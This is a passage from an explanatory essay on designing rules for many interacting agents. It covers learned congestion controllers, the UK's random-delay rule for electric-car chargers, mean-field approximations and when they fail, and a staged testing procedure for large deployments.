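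Later designs used reinforcement learning. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) trained a controller called Aurora with a fixed reward of 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss. Although Aurora learned with one sender on links of up to 6 megabits per second, it used nearly all of a 128-megabit link. Jay and colleagues named fairness and generalization as open problems, and later tests showed that Aurora did poorly when several flows of data competed.

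Those later tests led to a larger study. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) analyzed 6,270 flows on an emulated network to compare three controllers trained by reinforcement learning with a simpler learning method and two human designs, Cubic (the default in Linux) and BBRv3.

- Astraea, whose reward includes fairness, shared links very evenly within its training range, which covered network delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When four flows competed at 200 milliseconds, the first kept far more than its share.
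- Sage became more aggressive as the number of competing Cubic flows grew. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that it had learned from two-flow contests to push back harder under pressure.
- When bandwidth and delay changed every ten seconds, Cubic did best and BBRv3 came close, while the three trained controllers did much worse.

The human-designed controllers also had serious faults. Cubic treats every lost packet as congestion, so its rate collapsed when the researchers dropped packets at random. BBRv3 took nearly all the capacity from Cubic when router buffers were small. So the comparison is better evidence against relying on a trained controller outside its training range than against learning in general.

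A newer trained controller, Jury, leaves bandwidth out of the model's inputs, so the model treats fast and slow links alike. The model outputs a range of changes, and a formula picks one based on how much of the link the flow already occupies. Mazilu and colleagues cite results showing that Jury stays fair far beyond its training range, but they couldn't test it because its code wasn't available.

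### Ten minutes of random delay

Machines that never communicate can still act in unison if they follow the same clock. Britain requires new home and workplace chargers for electric cars to have default charging hours outside peak times. According to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), the evening peak ends at 10 pm on weekdays. If a million cars start charging then at 7 kilowatts each (invented figures), demand jumps by 7 gigawatts.

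The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* prevent this with a random delay. Each time a charger is about to start or change its rate, it picks a new delay, by default up to 600 seconds, to the nearest second. In the example, about 1,667 chargers then start every second, adding 12 megawatts. Because each charger picks independently, the number starting each second seldom varies by more than 5%. After ten minutes the load is still 7 gigawatts, but power stations have had time to respond.

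The ten-minute maximum also depends on N. With three million chargers, demand would climb three times as fast. The regulations therefore require every charger to support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and to allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely. Raising the maximum to 1,800 seconds would bring the climb back to 12 megawatts per second.

The delay doesn't apply if the owner cancels it, if the charger has already had an equivalent one, or if an outside company is controlling the charger to help balance the grid. In its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* consultation (2025), the UK government says it meant the first exception to cover one charging session at a time, but some companies read it as allowing a permanent opt-out. An owner gains nothing from the delay, since it protects everybody else's supply. If enough owners switched it off, the surge would return.

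The consultation calls the synchronized demand "herding" and proposes that cancelling the delay should affect only one session. The UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* include this change and extend the delay to home batteries and several kinds of electric heating. The consultation also recommends random delays after power cuts, when every appliance that had been running could restart at the same moment. It makes an exception for appliances switched on by hand, because people don't all do so in the same second.

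### Replacing the crowd with its distribution

When there are very many agents, a designer can use mean-field methods, which track the fraction of agents in each situation or making each choice instead of tracking each agent. If 300 agents can each be in one of ten places, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, but the distribution is only ten fractions.

The calculation solves for a self-consistent distribution. When 200 drivers choose between the two roads from earlier, the short road takes 120f minutes if a fraction f of them use it, and the long road takes 60 minutes.

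1. Guess the distribution, say f = 0.3.
2. Find the best choice for one driver, who is too small a part of the traffic to change f. The short road takes 36 minutes, so the driver takes it.
3. Work out what happens if everyone chooses this way. Now f = 1 and the short road takes 120 minutes, so the guess was wrong.
4. Adjust the guess and repeat until the choices reproduce it. This happens at f = 0.5, where both roads take 60 minutes.

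The answer is the same for 200,000 drivers if the short road's capacity grows in proportion. But this answer is the selfish equilibrium, which is wasteful: a planner would choose f = 0.25. Makkar and colleagues note that designers can use a similar approach to search for the best result for the whole population instead. Mean-field methods make large numbers of agents manageable, but the designer still has to choose the right objective.

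A real population is finite, so the calculation has an error. If each of N agents independently makes a choice with probability p, the fraction that do so typically differs from p by

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.5, that is 16 percentage points for ten agents, 5 for a hundred and 0.5 for ten thousand. Mathematicians have proved similar results for many mean-field games. An agent that follows the infinite-population solution among N others can usually gain at most about 1/√N by deviating. A mean-field design therefore gets more accurate as agents join and is least reliable in a small trial.

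### When the error doesn't shrink

This result holds only if agents are interchangeable, each has a negligible effect on the whole, they choose independently, and their rewards change smoothly with the distribution, and any of these conditions can fail in practice.

Copies of one model that read the same input break the independence condition. With the correlation of 0.1 from the earlier server example, the typical error stays above about 16 percentage points however many copies are deployed. The designer can often reduce this error by modelling the shared input, but only if they know about it. When a status page had two wordings, a single forecast that 50% of copies would choose server A was wrong every day. Separate forecasts for the two wordings, 34% and 66%, are each accurate to about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 copies.

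The smoothness condition does not hold when a system fails abruptly at a threshold. Suppose 1,000 independent agents each use a server with probability 0.5, and the server crashes if more than 500 arrive. The mean-field forecast is 500 arrivals, which is within capacity, but the server crashes in nearly half of all rounds. The same happens with a million agents and a capacity of 500,000.

The radio channel fails for a different reason. With p = 1/N, an average of one station sends per slot, so a forecast based on the average would be one message in every slot. Only about 37% of slots actually carry exactly one, however large N gets, because adding stations doesn't average out the variation when only one is expected to send. The same applies to robots that meet a few neighbours at a time, because the density of the whole floor is a poor guide to whether three of them are stuck in a doorway.

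Finally, some agents aren't negligible. If one agent assigns work to 999 others, as in Anthropic's theorem project, its mistakes don't average out.

### A test procedure

Designers can test a rule for these failures before a large deployment. The tests can begin in simulation, but physical robots jammed sooner than a simple model predicted, so some tests have to use the real system.

1. Vary the number of agents and their density separately. For robots that start with ten on 100 square metres, four runs are enough for a first look.

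| Robots | Floor, square metres | What differs from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Nothing |
| 100 | 1,000 | Number |
| 10 | 10 | Density |
| 100 | 100 | Number and density |

Doors, chargers, radio channels and support staff need the same treatment. If the second run still has one door, the load on that door has risen tenfold.

2. Test outside the range used for training, in both directions. Sivaraman and colleagues' rule for 1–100 senders did worst, relative to the ideal, with very few.

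3. Check that the test actually creates crowding. Mazilu and colleagues point out that several trained controllers had been tested with a single flow, which had no one to share with. Astraea's original tests may have flattered it in another way, because the published settings made the routers divide capacity evenly, whatever the senders did.

4. Use the copies, prompts and shared inputs that the deployment will use. Stand-ins that choose at random will hide the correlation. The test should also include an event that affects every agent at once, such as a blackout or an outdated status page.

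5. Report the spread of outcomes as well as the average, and do enough runs to catch rare failures. If 6% of runs jam, as in the earlier warehouse example, five runs have a 73% chance of missing the problem. It takes about 300 runs without a jam to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

6. Expand in stages, and measure what each added agent contributes. In the first worked example, where every agent slightly harms every other, a steadily doubling fleet would produce these totals:

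| Agents | Total points per step | Gain per added agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 190 | |
| 50 | 255 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | −4.9 |

The total still looks healthy at 50 agents, but each agent after the first 25 added an average of only 2.6 points, compared with 7.6 for each of the first 25. An operator who notices this will add five agents next rather than fifty. Before each stage, the operator should decide what result would stop the expansion, and then allow enough time during the stage for slow failures to appear.

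This last measure would not have helped predict the jams in the simulated warehouse, where output kept rising until the first ones occurred. The operator has to watch the count of failed runs there instead. Either measure helps only if the operator can remove agents quickly.

### Central assignment or local rules?

A central controller that knows how many agents there are and can see all of them doesn't need a rule that works for an unknown number. It can give each radio station its own time slot and use every slot, while stations that choose at random can use only about 37% of the slots.

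A coordinator's advantage can shrink as N grows, and in the two-server example it almost vanished with 900 agents. Good local rules can also perform nearly as well as a coordinator in small systems. In a simulation with two senders, Sivaraman and colleagues' best rule came within 5% of the ideal controller's throughput and 10% of its delay, even though the ideal controller had information no real one would have: every link speed and the moment each sender started or stopped.

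Much of the overhead comes from getting this information. A fixed schedule for 50 radio stations wastes 98% of the slots if only one station has anything to send. To avoid that, the controller has to query the stations, and the queries and replies take up slots too. The information also goes out of date. In the server experiment, a coordinator that relied on the outdated status report would have sent every job to the smaller server.

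Computing time can also grow quickly. The standard exact method for matching N robots to N jobs takes a number of steps roughly proportional to N³. At a billion steps per second, matching a thousand robots takes about a second, while matching 100,000, the number EMHS hoped to run in its warehouses, would take about 12 days. Approximate methods are much faster. Dividing the robots into 100 groups of 1,000 would also cut the time to under two minutes on one computer, but a robot in one group couldn't take a nearby job in another.

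A central controller is also a single point of failure. If it is down for 0.1% of the year, the whole fleet loses almost nine hours. With local rules, a robot that breaks down usually stops only its own work, unless it blocks the others. But if all the robots run the same software, a fault in it can stop them all at once.

The British proposals combine the two approaches. When a company controls an appliance directly, the random delay is turned off, because the controller can stagger the appliances and may need them to respond within seconds. The UK government plans to license these companies, partly because a badly timed command could switch thousands of appliances at once. After a power cut, an appliance with a central controller would cancel its old schedule and resume any load after a random delay. It would keep using random delays until it could reach the controller again.
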